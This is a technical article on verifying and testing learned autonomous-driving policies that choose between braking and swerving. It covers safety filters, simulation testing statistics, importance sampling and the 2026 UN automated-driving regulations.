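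The proof is by induction. The car starts in a state where it has an escape manoeuvre, and the filter accepts only actions that leave the car with another one. If the policy proposes no acceptable action, the car carries out the escape manoeuvre it already has. The proof relies on the filter's assumptions about grip, sensor errors and other drivers, but not on any property of the network.

Filters can also use probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) calculate the highest possible probability of avoiding a collision after each action, and allow only actions whose probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.99. If no action meets the threshold, the car takes the safest one. Their policy can brake at two strengths, hold its speed or accelerate.

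This threshold applies to one action at a time. The calculation assumes the car will choose the safest actions afterwards, but the policy may take another small risk at the next step. If it takes 20 actions that each have a 0.9% chance of leading to a collision, its chance of avoiding a collision is only about 83%, even though every action passed the test. A limit for the whole journey would have to account for the risk already taken.

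### A safe set learned from driving data

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for calculating safe sets. It uses a function h that is negative when the car is safe and positive when it isn't. The value V of a state is the highest h the car will reach if it is controlled as well as possible against the worst disturbances. The safe set contains all states where V is zero or less. If swerving left would give a highest h of −0.5, swerving right −0.3 and braking +2, V is −0.5 and the state is safe. V depends only on the best option, so it doesn't show how many other safe options there are.

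Calculating V exactly on a grid is impractical for a realistic model of a car, so Jiang and colleagues trained a network to estimate it. Their h combines the car's distance from the obstacle with its distance from losing stability. Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs, which the researchers mirrored and shifted to produce about 4.4 million examples. Mirroring gives the network equally good data for swerves to the left and right.

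They used the estimate during training, not as a filter on the finished policy. A state in the safe set adds no penalty, while a state outside it adds a penalty that grows with V. The algorithm also adjusts the weight of this penalty to keep the total penalty below a limit.

All three versions of the method avoided collisions in every simulated run, over ten random seeds. In 100% of runs, the complete version also got past the obstacle and reached its target without leaving the road or turning too far. The version that used only the current value of h instead of V did this in 70% of runs, and the version that kept V but adjusted the penalty in a simpler way did it in 90%. Looking ahead therefore seems to have helped the car recover after the swerve more than it helped the car avoid the collision.

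The researchers then compared the policy with a conventional planner in a real car at about 15 m/s on a slippery surface, with electronic stability control switched off. The learned policy reduced the peak sideways speed from 1.24 to 0.67 m/s and the peak rate of turning from 32.1 to 15.5 degrees per second. It also used less than half the steering angle. These figures come from a single comparison, so they don't show how often the policy would succeed.

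None of this proves that the policy is safe. In the theory, V allows for the worst disturbance, but the training formula uses the next state that the sensors recorded. The network may also be wrong in states that the drivers never reached. The recorded drivers could brake and steer, but the policy can only steer, so a state may count as safe only because braking would work.

### A filter that only brakes

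A filter that can only brake is much easier to prove safe. For a stationary obstacle, it only has to check that the car will still have at least its stopping distance, v²/(2a), after the next action. It doesn't have to check whether the next lane is free or model how the car behaves in a skid.

The disadvantage appears when an obstacle is first visible at a distance where only steering works, which at 20 m/s is between 17.9 and 25 m. With the earlier pedestrian 20 m ahead, a brake-only filter would rule out the swerve, so the car would always hit them, though at a reduced speed. The gap between the distances needed to steer clear and to stop is wider on slippery roads. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a car at 15 m/s would need about 38 m to stop. The obstacle's centre is at the 40 m mark and both vehicles are modelled as 5 m long, so a car starting at the 0 m mark would have only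 about 35 m.

A brake-only filter can also interrupt a swerve that would have worked. At 20 m/s, the filter takes control 25 m from the obstacle if the car is still in line with it. Full braking then uses all the grip, so the car can't continue to steer. The car should still stop in time, but the braking may surprise a driver close behind. To avoid this interruption, the policy has to begin its swerve about 43 m from the obstacle.

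Designers could give the filter a second escape manoeuvre, such as a swerve into the left lane when that lane is empty. Kamran and colleagues already combine two escapes, stopping and leaving the intersection, although their car doesn't choose where to steer. Adding a swerve would cover the distances between 17.9 and 25 m, but the proof would have to account for the traffic in the next lane, the room needed to straighten up and the grip of the tyres.

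### How a filter can cause switching

A filter that allows steering can introduce a switching boundary into a smooth policy. Suppose the car is on the centre line, 18 m from the obstacle, and can avoid it only by steering almost fully left or right. A common filter design replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, so it turns a proposal to steer very slightly left into a full swerve to the left, and a proposal to steer very slightly right into a full swerve to the right.

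As shown earlier, no continuous policy can avoid a collision from every position across the lane at this distance, so a filter that does must make the combined system discontinuous. A tester who examined only the network would find smooth steering and miss the boundary where the combined system switches manoeuvre.

A filter can also switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose a brake-only filter assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s², but the car achieves 9 m/s², and the policy would hold its speed. The filter starts braking 25 m from the obstacle. By the time the car has slowed to 14 m/s, it has enough spare stopping distance for the filter to return control for 0.1 s. The braking stops, and the policy may begin to steer before the filter takes over again. The policy's training may never have included a half-braked state like this.

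Training the policy together with its filter can reduce such interventions. Kamran and colleagues end a training run and deduct points whenever the filter rejects an action. Their trained policy needed 83% fewer interventions than a rule-based one that always chose the fastest safe action, and took only slightly longer to cross. For the interventions that remain, the filter could keep its chosen manoeuvre until the car is clear or has stopped. It would then have to store that choice, and the proof would have to include the stored choice in the state, as the aircraft proof did with its count of reversals.

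## Testing a policy that switches manoeuvre

When a driving system is too complex to prove safe, engineers test it in many scenarios, usually in a simulator. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin describe the usual procedure in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. A scenario is a list of values for variables such as the road layout, the weather and the movements of other vehicles. The simulator builds a virtual world from this list, and the driving system controls one car in it, returning a command at every small time step. Afterwards, a program checks the recording for violations such as collisions.

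Engineers can test only some of the possible values, so they infer that a car that is safe at two nearby values is probably safe at those in between.

### Why two safe tests may not cover the gap

This inference assumes that the car's smallest clearance from the obstacle changes by at most L metres for each metre that its starting position moves. If two starts d metres apart give clearances c₁ and c₂, the clearance from any start between them is then at least (c₁ + c₂ − Ld)/2. With clearances of 0.5 m and starts 10 cm apart, every start in between is safe as long as L is below 10. A policy that steers the same way from every start is well below that limit, with an L of about 1, because a car that starts 1 cm further right also passes about 1 cm further right.

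The condition can fail when the car passes on the left from one start and on the right from the other. If the policy changes steeply but continuously between them, the clearance may fall from 0.5 m to zero when the start moves by 1 cm, which makes L at least 50. If the policy jumps from one manoeuvre to the other, every start in between may be safe. Tests at the two original starts can't distinguish these cases, so the tester should record the manoeuvre as well as the verdict, and bisect any gap between starts where the manoeuvre changes.

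Engineers also can't safely assume that a car that copes with a hard setting will cope with an easier one. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested seven driving systems in CARLA, a widely used simulator. In one set of scenarios, they placed a vending machine and two waste bins further and further into an otherwise open road. A learned system called TFv6 did not pass the objects in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing stood in its lane. It passed cleanly every time only at the setting where the objects stood furthest into the road.

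### How many random tests it takes

Suppose the tester picks starting positions uniformly at random over a 4 m range, and the car fails only from a band 2 cm wide within it. Each test has a probability p = 0.02/4 = 0.5% of landing in the band, so n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A hundred tests all miss it about 61% of the time. The tester needs 598 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

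These numbers depend on how the starting positions are spread. The table compares an even spread with a bell curve that is centred on the lane and has a standard deviation of 20 cm.

| Spread of starts | Failure band | Chance that one test lands in it | Chance that 100 tests miss it | Tests for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 4 m | 2 cm, anywhere | 0.5% | 61% | 598 |
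| Even over 4 m | 2 mm, anywhere | 0.05% | 95% | 5,990 |
| Bell curve | 2 cm, at the lane centre | 4.0% | 1.7% | 74 |
| Bell curve | 2 cm, 50 cm from the centre | 0.18% | 84% | about 1,700 |

The same car therefore has a failure rate of 0.18%, 0.5% or 4%, depending on where the band lies and where cars drive. A rate from simulation applies to real roads only if the simulated starts resemble the real ones. If 598 tests produce no failures, they support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.5% for that spread of starts, but a failure band could still exist.

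An evenly spaced grid does better in this example, because at least one of 201 starts 2 cm apart must land in the band. But a grid grows quickly as the tester adds speed, heading and other quantities, while the number of random tests needed depends only on p. Extra quantities can still lower p. If the car fails in only a tenth of the tested speed range, p falls to 0.05% and the tester needs ten times as many random tests.

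A thin band can cause many failures across a large fleet. Suppose 100,000 cars run the same network and each meets this hazard once every ten years, with starts spread evenly over 4 m. Of the 10,000 encounters a year, about 50 would fail with a 2 cm band. Even a 2 mm band, which 100 random tests would probably miss, would cause about five failures a year. Because all the cars share this band, a road layout that guides them into it could cause the same crash repeatedly.

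### What an average hides

Averaging over runs with different manoeuvres can give a value that is not close to any of them. If half the runs end with the car stopped 5 m from the obstacle and the other half pass it with 0.2 m to spare, the mean clearance is 2.6 m, which hides how close the passes were. Time to collision, the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed of approach, has the same problem. If its lowest value is 3 s in half the runs and 0.6 s in the others, the mean is 1.8 s, which looks comfortable.

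The two manoeuvres also need different measurements. For a pass, the tester should report the side clearance and whether the car returned to its lane. For a stop, the tester should report the remaining distance and also the deceleration, because hard braking risks a rear-end collision.

A pass rate can hide an unsafe manoeuvre in a similar way. Suppose a car avoids a collision in 990 of 1,000 runs.

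| Manoeuvre attempted | Runs | Collisions | Collision rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 800 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 0.5% |
| Pass left | 180 | 2 | 1.1% | 0.1 to 4.0% |
| Pass right | 20 | 8 | 40% | 19 to 64% |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.5 to 1.8% |

The policy succeeds in 99% of tests overall but fails in 40% of its attempts to pass on the right. To detect this, the tester has to label each attempt separately from its result, for example by whether the car first moves 20 cm to the left or to the right. Otherwise the failed passes would be recorded only as "collided".

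The collision rate may be high on the right because the policy passes there only when the obstacle appears very late. Braking might have failed more often in those cases, so the high rate doesn't prove that the policy chose badly. The tester can check by forcing the car to brake or pass left from the same 20 starts. If either manoeuvre avoids the collisions, the policy should have chosen it. Otherwise, the tester should look at how well the car performed the pass and whether the hazard was avoidable.

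Twenty runs are also too few to approve a rare manoeuvre. Even if none had ended in a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as 14% (one-sided 95% limit). Random testing would take about 30,000 runs to produce 598 passes on the right, but a tester who knows which starts lead to that manoeuvre can use only those.

### Separating the decision from the driving

For each driving system, Bulat and colleagues report one curve for the probability that the car attempts a passage and another for the probability that it gets through without contact. In their main example, two parked cars leave a corridor that ranges in width from 3.64 m to zero, and each system is tested three times at each width. The researchers label a corridor blocked if it is narrower than 2.30 m, which allows for the 1.84 m car, its mirrors and a margin.

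CARLA's usual driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for violations. Results for four of the learned systems show that this score doesn't separate the two abilities.

| System | Mean score, passable widths | Mean score, blocked widths | Stops in 12 blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 75.5 | 52.2 | 0 |
| TF++ | 78.1 | 40.6 | 12 |
| TFv6 | 76.9 | 39.1 | 12 |
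| BridgeDrive | 76.0 | 36.1 | 0 |

SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 blocked runs but scored higher than the systems that stopped, because it completed more of the route. BridgeDrive also hit them every time and scored lowest, so the score doesn't consistently favour stopping or hitting the cars.

Bulat and colleagues propose a measure called decision accuracy. It averages the share of passable cases in which the car gets through cleanly and the share of blocked cases in which it stops. A car that always stops scores 0.5. Over three sets of scenarios, two of which involved turning across oncoming traffic, TFv6 scored 0.60 and BridgeDrive 0.26, although their average driving scores were close, at 75.5 and 71.8. In 29 of the oncoming-traffic cases, the gap was too short and the car should have waited. TFv6 waited in six of them, BridgeDrive in three and the other learned systems in none.

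The labels depend on the margins chosen. When the researchers varied these margins, the best and worst systems kept their ranks, but the middle of the ranking changed. Decision accuracy is an average of two shares, so any report should give both.

### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

Because random tests rarely land in a thin band, engineers also use algorithms that search for failures. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) trained such an algorithm against Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The algorithm earned 100 points if there was a collision. Otherwise, it earned more points when the time to collision was shorter.

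In one experiment, the algorithm controlled the weather, the time of day and another vehicle. It learned to create dense fog, which prevented Apollo from reading the traffic lights, so the car stopped. In the second experiment, it controlled only the other vehicle's speed and learned to reverse that vehicle into Apollo's path. Each experiment produced one kind of problem. A search that is rewarded for any failure has little incentive to find a second kind, just as a driving policy that can pass on the left has little incentive to learn to pass on the right.

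### How importance sampling can miss a failure

Importance sampling estimates how often a car fails. The tester draws scenarios from a proposal distribution that favours likely failures, then weights the results to correct for oversampling them (outlined in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*).

If a start x has probability density p(x) on the road and q(x) in the test, a failure from that start counts as p(x)/q(x) failures.

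Suppose the car fails when it starts in either of two bands in the 4 m range: one 2 cm wide in the middle and one 1 cm wide near an edge. The true failure rate is then 0.75%. If an earlier search found only the middle band, the tester might draw all 1,000 starts from the 40 cm around it. These starts are ten times as dense as they would be if spread evenly over the full range, so each failure counts as 0.1. About 50 runs fail, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.1/1,000 = 0.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.6%. This narrow interval excludes the true rate because no run started in the band near the edge.

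The tester could draw 200 of the 1,000 starts from the whole range. This removes the bias on average, but the chance that any of the 200 lands in the edge band is only 39%. A single failure there would count as five failures and double the estimate to about 1%.

*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes the same bias. It also shows mode averaging in the test itself, with a proposal distribution that covers two failure regions by placing many samples between them, where failures are unlikely. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that an existing sampler missed one of three failure regions in an example and gave a biased estimate of the failure probability. Its own method uses heavier-tailed distributions, which place more samples far from the failures already found.

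### Samplers that cover several kinds of failure

In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to generate sensor errors that make a simulated car crash. The car crosses an intersection along a fixed path, controlling only its acceleration, while another vehicle arrives from one of four directions. In each round, the model generates errors, the simulator runs them, and the model trains on those that brought the vehicles closest together.

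The researchers compared it with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a single bell curve to the failures. Coverage measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variety of real failures a sampler reproduces.

| Other vehicle comes from | Failures per million ordinary runs | Diffusion: failure rate, coverage | Cross-entropy: failure rate, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| South (the car's own road) | 1.45 | 21.3%, 0.80 | 0%, none |
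| North | 757 | 0.48%, 0.90 | 1.30%, 0.48 |
| West | 21.7 | 0.94%, 0.43 | 0.69%, 0.24 |
| East | 92.5 | 1.60%, 0.78 | 1.38%, 0.38 |

For vehicles from the north, the cross-entropy method produced more failures per run but covered only about half the variety of failures. A tester who compared samplers by failure rate alone would choose it. The diffusion model covered more of the variety in every case, although its coverage of 0.43 for vehicles from the west still misses a large part of the failures.

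Calculating coverage required a reference set of real failures, which took three weeks of ordinary simulation on a computer cluster to collect, even with the sensor noise set high enough to produce a reasonable number of failures. For a car that fails much less often, testers would have no such reference and couldn't tell how much a sampler had missed.

A diffusion model can also concentrate on one kind of failure. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a similar intersection, where failures involving vehicles from the north dominated the training data. The model missed failures from the other directions, so the researchers trained a separate model for each direction.

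The same remedy would suit a policy with several manoeuvres. A tester could search separately for failed stops, failed passes on the left and failed passes on the right, so that the most common kind doesn't dominate the results. This works only for manoeuvres the tester already knows about.

Other methods are designed to find the groups automatically. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) uses a proposal with several components and evaluates it on tasks that include aircraft ground collision avoidance. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, also combine several samplers. They add a term to the training objective that pushes the samplers apart, and spread some of the early samples more widely. Their method doesn't require knowing in advance how many kinds of failure exist or where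 they are, but no method can guarantee finding them all in a limited number of runs.

### Whether the same test gives the same result

A stochastic policy may pass a test once and fail it the next time. If it crashes in 5% of runs from a particular start, testers need 59 runs from that start to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. Fixing the policy's random seed makes the result repeatable, but the test covers only one of the policy's possible responses.

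A tester estimating the overall failure rate learns more by using a new start for every run than by repeating starts. Deciding whether one particular start is safe requires repeated runs from that start.

Simulators can also produce different results across repeated runs that should be identical. Osikowicz and colleagues ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the TF++ system. In 96 of them (43.6%), the number or type of violations changed between runs, and 46 produced at least three different results. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator tested with a different driving system, results changed between runs in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

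One of those three involved a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In some runs the car stayed in the middle lane and finished safely, while in others it moved to the right lane and hit the pavement. Small differences between runs could cause this near a switching boundary, but the researchers didn't test for one.

The count includes only violations, so it leaves out changes from one safe manoeuvre to another. The stable results in MetaDrive therefore don't show that the car always chose the same manoeuvre.

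The source of the variation differs between studies. Osikowicz and colleagues found that most CARLA runs diverged almost immediately, usually while the simulator was setting up the scenario. Bulat and colleagues repeated one CARLA scenario with the same seed and got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2, but their runs matched exactly until a collision. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) had earlier identified collisions and heavy computer load as causes of variation in CARLA.

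Repeating each test is a partial remedy. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) ran every case five times in CARLA and counted the verdicts. Resetting the simulator properly also helps. Tetteh and Fleming found that MetaDrive can change the traffic at each reset even with the same scenario seed, so they fixed the traffic and created a new simulator for every run.

Exact repeatability doesn't make a test representative. *SUV* (2026) reports that six evaluations of the same trained planner on NAVSIM all gave an average score of 90.84. But the scores for individual scenes had a standard deviation of 17.84, so results varied widely between scenes despite the stable average. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that a failure found in one simulator may not occur in another, and shows the same lane-keeping system driving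 quite differently in different simulators. A failure band only centimetres wide could easily move or disappear when the simulator changes.

### Retesting after retraining

Regression testing checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. For ordinary software, engineers often rerun only the tests that concern the changed code. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that this relies on changes having local effects, which isn't a safe assumption for autonomous systems. Retraining is an extreme case because it can change every weight in the network. The earlier results from different seeds show that behaviour can change even when the method and reward stay the same.

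The clearest example comes from a warehouse robot that Bulat and colleagues tested before and after further training. In one set of scenarios, stacks of boxes narrowed an aisle. The original robot stopped in all 15 runs in which the gap was too small, but got through only 11 of 35 passable gaps without contact. After further training of the whole network, the robot got through all 35 passable gaps but also drove into the stacks in all 15 blocked runs.

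These boxes weren't part of the additional training, which used two other kinds of obstacle. Decision accuracy averaged over all three kinds rose from 0.34 to 0.50, so a developer who looked only at that average would have seen an improvement. The study covers one robot and two retrained versions, but neither version stopped at any of the blocked gaps.

*Bug2Scenario* (2026) turns a known failure into a family of similar scenarios that engineers can rerun after each update. The method checks that each variant triggers the original cause of the failure rather than an unrelated violation. These tests can help confirm a repair, but they can miss failures that have moved to other starting positions. Suppose the old policy failed when the car started between 0 and 2 cm from the lane centre, and the tester reruns 21 starts from −10 to +10 cm. If the new policy fails between 30 and 32 cm, it passes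 every test. The tester therefore also has to search the whole range again.

Differential testing compares the old and new versions directly. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, search for scenarios where the two behave differently. They point out that several manoeuvres may be acceptable and that experts sometimes disagree about the right one, so a difference alone doesn't show that the update made the car worse.

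CoCoMagic uses rules about how driving behaviour should change when the scenario changes. It alters a scenario, for example by adding a pedestrian or changing the weather, and measures how far each version of the driving system breaks the rule. The search algorithm keeps scenarios and alterations in separate groups and improves both together. It then uses simple if-then rules to describe when the versions behave differently. In CARLA, it found more distinct and severe differences than the baseline searches.

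For the blocked lane, one such rule could be that a mirror-image start should lead to an equally safe drive. Requiring the same manoeuvre would be too strict, since a car that starts on the other side may correctly pass on the other side.

CoCoMagic searches for differences in rule violations, so it may miss an update that changes safe stops into safe passes. To find such changes, the tester can run both versions from the same starts and count the drives with each combination of old and new manoeuvre. Comparing only the totals for each manoeuvre is not enough, because they stay the same if 100 starts change from left to right and another 100 from right to left.

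When developers train several versions of a policy and keep one that passes a fixed set of tests, that version may have passed by chance. If three versions each have a failure rate of 0.5% but fail in different situations, the chance that at least one passes 100 random tests is about 94%. The developers should therefore test the chosen version again, from starting conditions that were not used to choose it.

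## What approval requires, and whether the manoeuvre must be predictable

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted rules that *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes as the first internationally harmonised framework for automated vehicles. Under these rules, the manufacturer has to argue that its car is safe and support that argument with evidence, because passing a fixed list of driving tests isn't enough. If the driving policy switches between manoeuvres, the argument has to cover the switching too.

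### Two regulations with different starting dates

The forum adopted two regulations, according to the motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). Each belongs to a separate international agreement, which is probably why reports of their starting dates differ.

The first is a Global Technical Regulation (GTR) under a 1998 agreement. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a GTR formally exists once the forum votes for it. Each country then decides how much of it to put into national law, so the vote alone does not bind manufacturers.

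The second, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified these members of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the draft is considered adopted after six months and enters into force the same day. This will probably happen around 30 January 2027, so early reports of entry into force within a month can't be right for this regulation.

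The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement, but its manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of applying for approval. The law firm Sidley writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, though the text may still influence them.

### What a manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the last car is taken out of service. UN News (2026) reports that auditors must check this system and that test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria. One of the last amendments before the vote, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation tool. For a switching policy, one such limit is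 how accurately the simulator places the boundary.

Sidley describes the safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars, report safety-relevant events and fit a data recorder.

In March 2026, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (session report in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). This approach leaves the manufacturer free to choose how to deal with several possible manoeuvres, but gives it little guidance on how much evidence is enough.

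### What the rules ask of the car's behaviour

Sidley quotes the draft GTR's main rule on collisions for an automated driving system (ADS): "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If one is unavoidable, the system must aim to reduce the severity of the collision. Sidley notes that the draft contains no quantitative performance requirements and doesn't prescribe any technology.

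The draft also requires the system to drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, supported the GTR but objected that nobody can yet measure this standard. It also pointed out that the draft doesn't specify how many test scenarios are enough, which it thinks could create an "infinite test space".

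GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for the official guidance that would let manufacturers explain how they apply the human standard. They could compare the car with a model driver or examine its behaviour directly, and neither approach would be preferred in advance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance document is on the forum's agenda for 16 to 20 November 2026.

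None of the provisions that Sidley or the Alliance quotes requires a car to repeat the same manoeuvre in the same situation. In its 22-page, section-by-section comment on the draft, the Alliance objects to many requirements as too strict or too vague, and it would probably have objected to a rule requiring repeatable manoeuvres. Both worked from the draft, however, which the forum amended further before the vote.

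The European Union has its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) welcomed the draft's requirement that a car anticipate hazards, but complained that the assessment didn't explicitly cover this ability.

Slowing down before a possible hazard can make the choice of manoeuvre much simpler. If a car slows from 20 to 14 m/s before passing a parked van, its stopping distance falls from 25 to 12.3 m, slightly less than the 12.5 m it would need to steer clear at the lower speed. At 14 m/s, a car that always brakes can therefore avoid any stationary obstacle that a swerving car could avoid, which isn't true at 20 m/s.

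### Regulation 157 and its model driver

An older rule, UN Regulation 157, is more specific because it covers a narrower task. It applies to automated lane keeping on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original text, reproduced by MarkLines, limited such systems to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h.

Under this regulation, the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The text reproduced by Lexploria also requires the system to avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely without causing another one.

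To help decide which collisions are preventable, the regulation's guidance describes a model driver who brakes but never steers. This driver takes 0.4 s to recognise a danger, another 0.75 s to start braking, and then 0.6 s to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

At 20 m/s, the model driver travels 23 m before touching the brake and needs about 55 m in total to stop. If this driver were the only standard, a collision with an obstacle that first appears 40 m ahead would count as unpreventable, even though an automated car that reacts at once could stop in 25 m. The separate duty to avoid any collision the car safely can covers such cases.

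The original text also prohibited the car from crossing the lane marking in an emergency, though it could brake or swerve within its lane. If an obstacle filled the lane, the car could only brake. This made the manoeuvre predictable, but a car that met the obstacle too late to stop had to hit it.

### Learned software and its updates

Regulators have discussed for several years whether learned software needs special rules. At a 2022 meeting of the UNECE working party on automated vehicles, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a French delegate stressed that authorities must be able to check that such systems work properly. The carmakers' representative agreed with the working party that a new version of AI software needs approval if the software is relevant to the vehicle's approval.

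A year later, CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) stated that existing vehicle regulations also work for machine learning as carmakers currently use it. An expert at the meeting where the carmakers presented the paper praised it for describing good practice, which includes freezing software before deployment. Freezing keeps the network's weights fixed after testing, so the car can't change its manoeuvres by learning on the road. However, a frozen network can still have switching boundaries or make random choices.

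ISO/PAS 8800, an international document published in 2024, covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It deals directly with learned components, including how to set safety requirements for them, choose their data and argue that they are safe enough. It is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes it binding.

How large an update must be to need a new approval is still undecided. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a list of future work for the UN drafting group includes "system updates and thresholds". Retraining makes it hard to set a sensible threshold. The number of changed weights is not a useful measure, because retraining changes almost all of them every time. An average safety score can rise while the car loses its ability to stop, as the warehouse robot did after further training.

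A more useful measure might be the share of encounters in which the manoeuvre changes. If starts are spread evenly over 4 m and a switching boundary moves by 2 cm, the manoeuvre changes in 0.5% of encounters. The authority can't judge from this share whether the update is safe, since the new manoeuvre may fail in all of them, but it can use the measure to identify which encounters to examine first.

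### The argument for a predictable manoeuvre

Even if no rule demands it, there is an engineering argument that only a car with a predictable manoeuvre can be approved:

1. Approval generalises from the situations that somebody has tested to those that nobody has.
2. This is justified only if the car's behaviour varies gradually between them.
3. The behaviour of a policy with switching boundaries does not vary gradually.

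The first premise is only partly true. Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer must satisfy the inspectors about untested conditions by explaining its safety approach, so approval can rest on analysis as well as tests. For example, a proof that a safety filter always leaves the car an escape manoeuvre covers untested states, whatever the policy proposes.

The second premise is too strong. The car must not switch suddenly between safe and unsafe, but its manoeuvre can change suddenly while it stays safe. In the blocked lane, a policy can be safe from every start if it jumps between left and right, but not if it changes sides gradually and never stops the car.

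The argument would also exclude cars that regulators should want to approve. In the crossing-traffic example, only a policy with a jump is safe from every starting point, so an authority that accepted no jumps would have to reject every safe policy.

A car may pass two tests safely but change manoeuvre at some unknown point between the tested conditions. The manufacturer therefore has to find out where the manoeuvre changes, or show that the car is safe whichever manoeuvre it uses.

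A policy can also be predictable in the sense that it is repeatable, or in the sense that its engineers know what it might do. A deterministic policy always responds to the same input in the same way, but its engineers may not know which inputs make it switch from one manoeuvre to another. An authority has more reason to trust a policy that passes an obstacle on either side with equal probability, if its engineers have shown that both sides are safe.

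This also makes it hard to turn predictability into a test. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) mention metrics and checklists as one way to make regulation of automated vehicles concrete, which would give companies more legal certainty. But a car that drove into the obstacle every time would meet a metric that required the same manoeuvre in 99% of repeated runs.

### A separate argument for each manoeuvre

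A safety case can treat each manoeuvre separately. For the blocked lane, it might contain these claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car chooses to stop only where it has room to stop | Brake tests and stopping distances | Less grip than the tests assumed |
| The car passes only on a side that is free | Tests with cyclists and other cars beside the obstacle | A road user hidden from the sensors |
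| The car doesn't change manoeuvre too late | Tests that start halfway through a manoeuvre | Sensor errors near a boundary |
| The car has no other manoeuvres | A search across starting states, and repeated draws if the policy is random | A narrow region between the tested starts |

The last claim is the hardest to support, because tests can miss a rare manoeuvre. With a working safety filter, the manufacturer can claim instead that no manoeuvre can take the car out of the safe set, so it does not need to claim that it has found every one.

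A car that can only brake needs a shorter safety case because the case doesn't have to include claims about the next lane. This gives manufacturers a commercial reason to prefer a predictable manoeuvre, especially while nobody has defined how many scenarios are sufficient. Whether predictability justifies the collisions that only a swerve could have avoided depends on how often obstacles appear too late for braking and how often a swerve would hit somebody else.

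### Human drivers vary too

The Leeds simulator study found that people also brake or swerve depending on the geometry and their own preferences, and authorities still license them. The UN rules compare the car's safety with that of a competent and careful driver. Such a driver might reasonably brake or swerve, so the comparison doesn't by itself favour either manoeuvre.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because a driving examiner sees a learner for perhaps an hour and otherwise relies on general knowledge of people. Someone who stops for a pram will almost certainly stop for a wheelchair. An examiner can't assume this of a network, since networks that behave identically in one test may behave differently in the next, as the simulated taxis did.

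Human variation is therefore a good reason not to insist on a single manoeuvre, but a poor reason to accept a short test.

### When other people react to the manoeuvre

Bounding the outcome for the car itself isn't enough if the manoeuvre affects others. Suppose another driver is following 20 m behind, with both vehicles travelling at 20 m/s and able to brake at 8 m/s². If the car brakes fully and the driver behind reacts in 0.8 s, they stop 4 m apart. A surprised driver who takes 1.5 s hits the car at a speed difference of 12 m/s.

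Swerving can be just as dangerous for the driver behind as braking, because both can take that driver by surprise. If the car starts to swerve 40 m from the obstacle, it has moved clear after 0.89 s. Assuming the car is 5 m long, the driver behind first sees the obstacle at that moment, about 47 m ahead. A driver who reacts in 0.8 s needs 41 m to stop and can do so in time, but one who takes 1.5 s needs 55 m and cannot.

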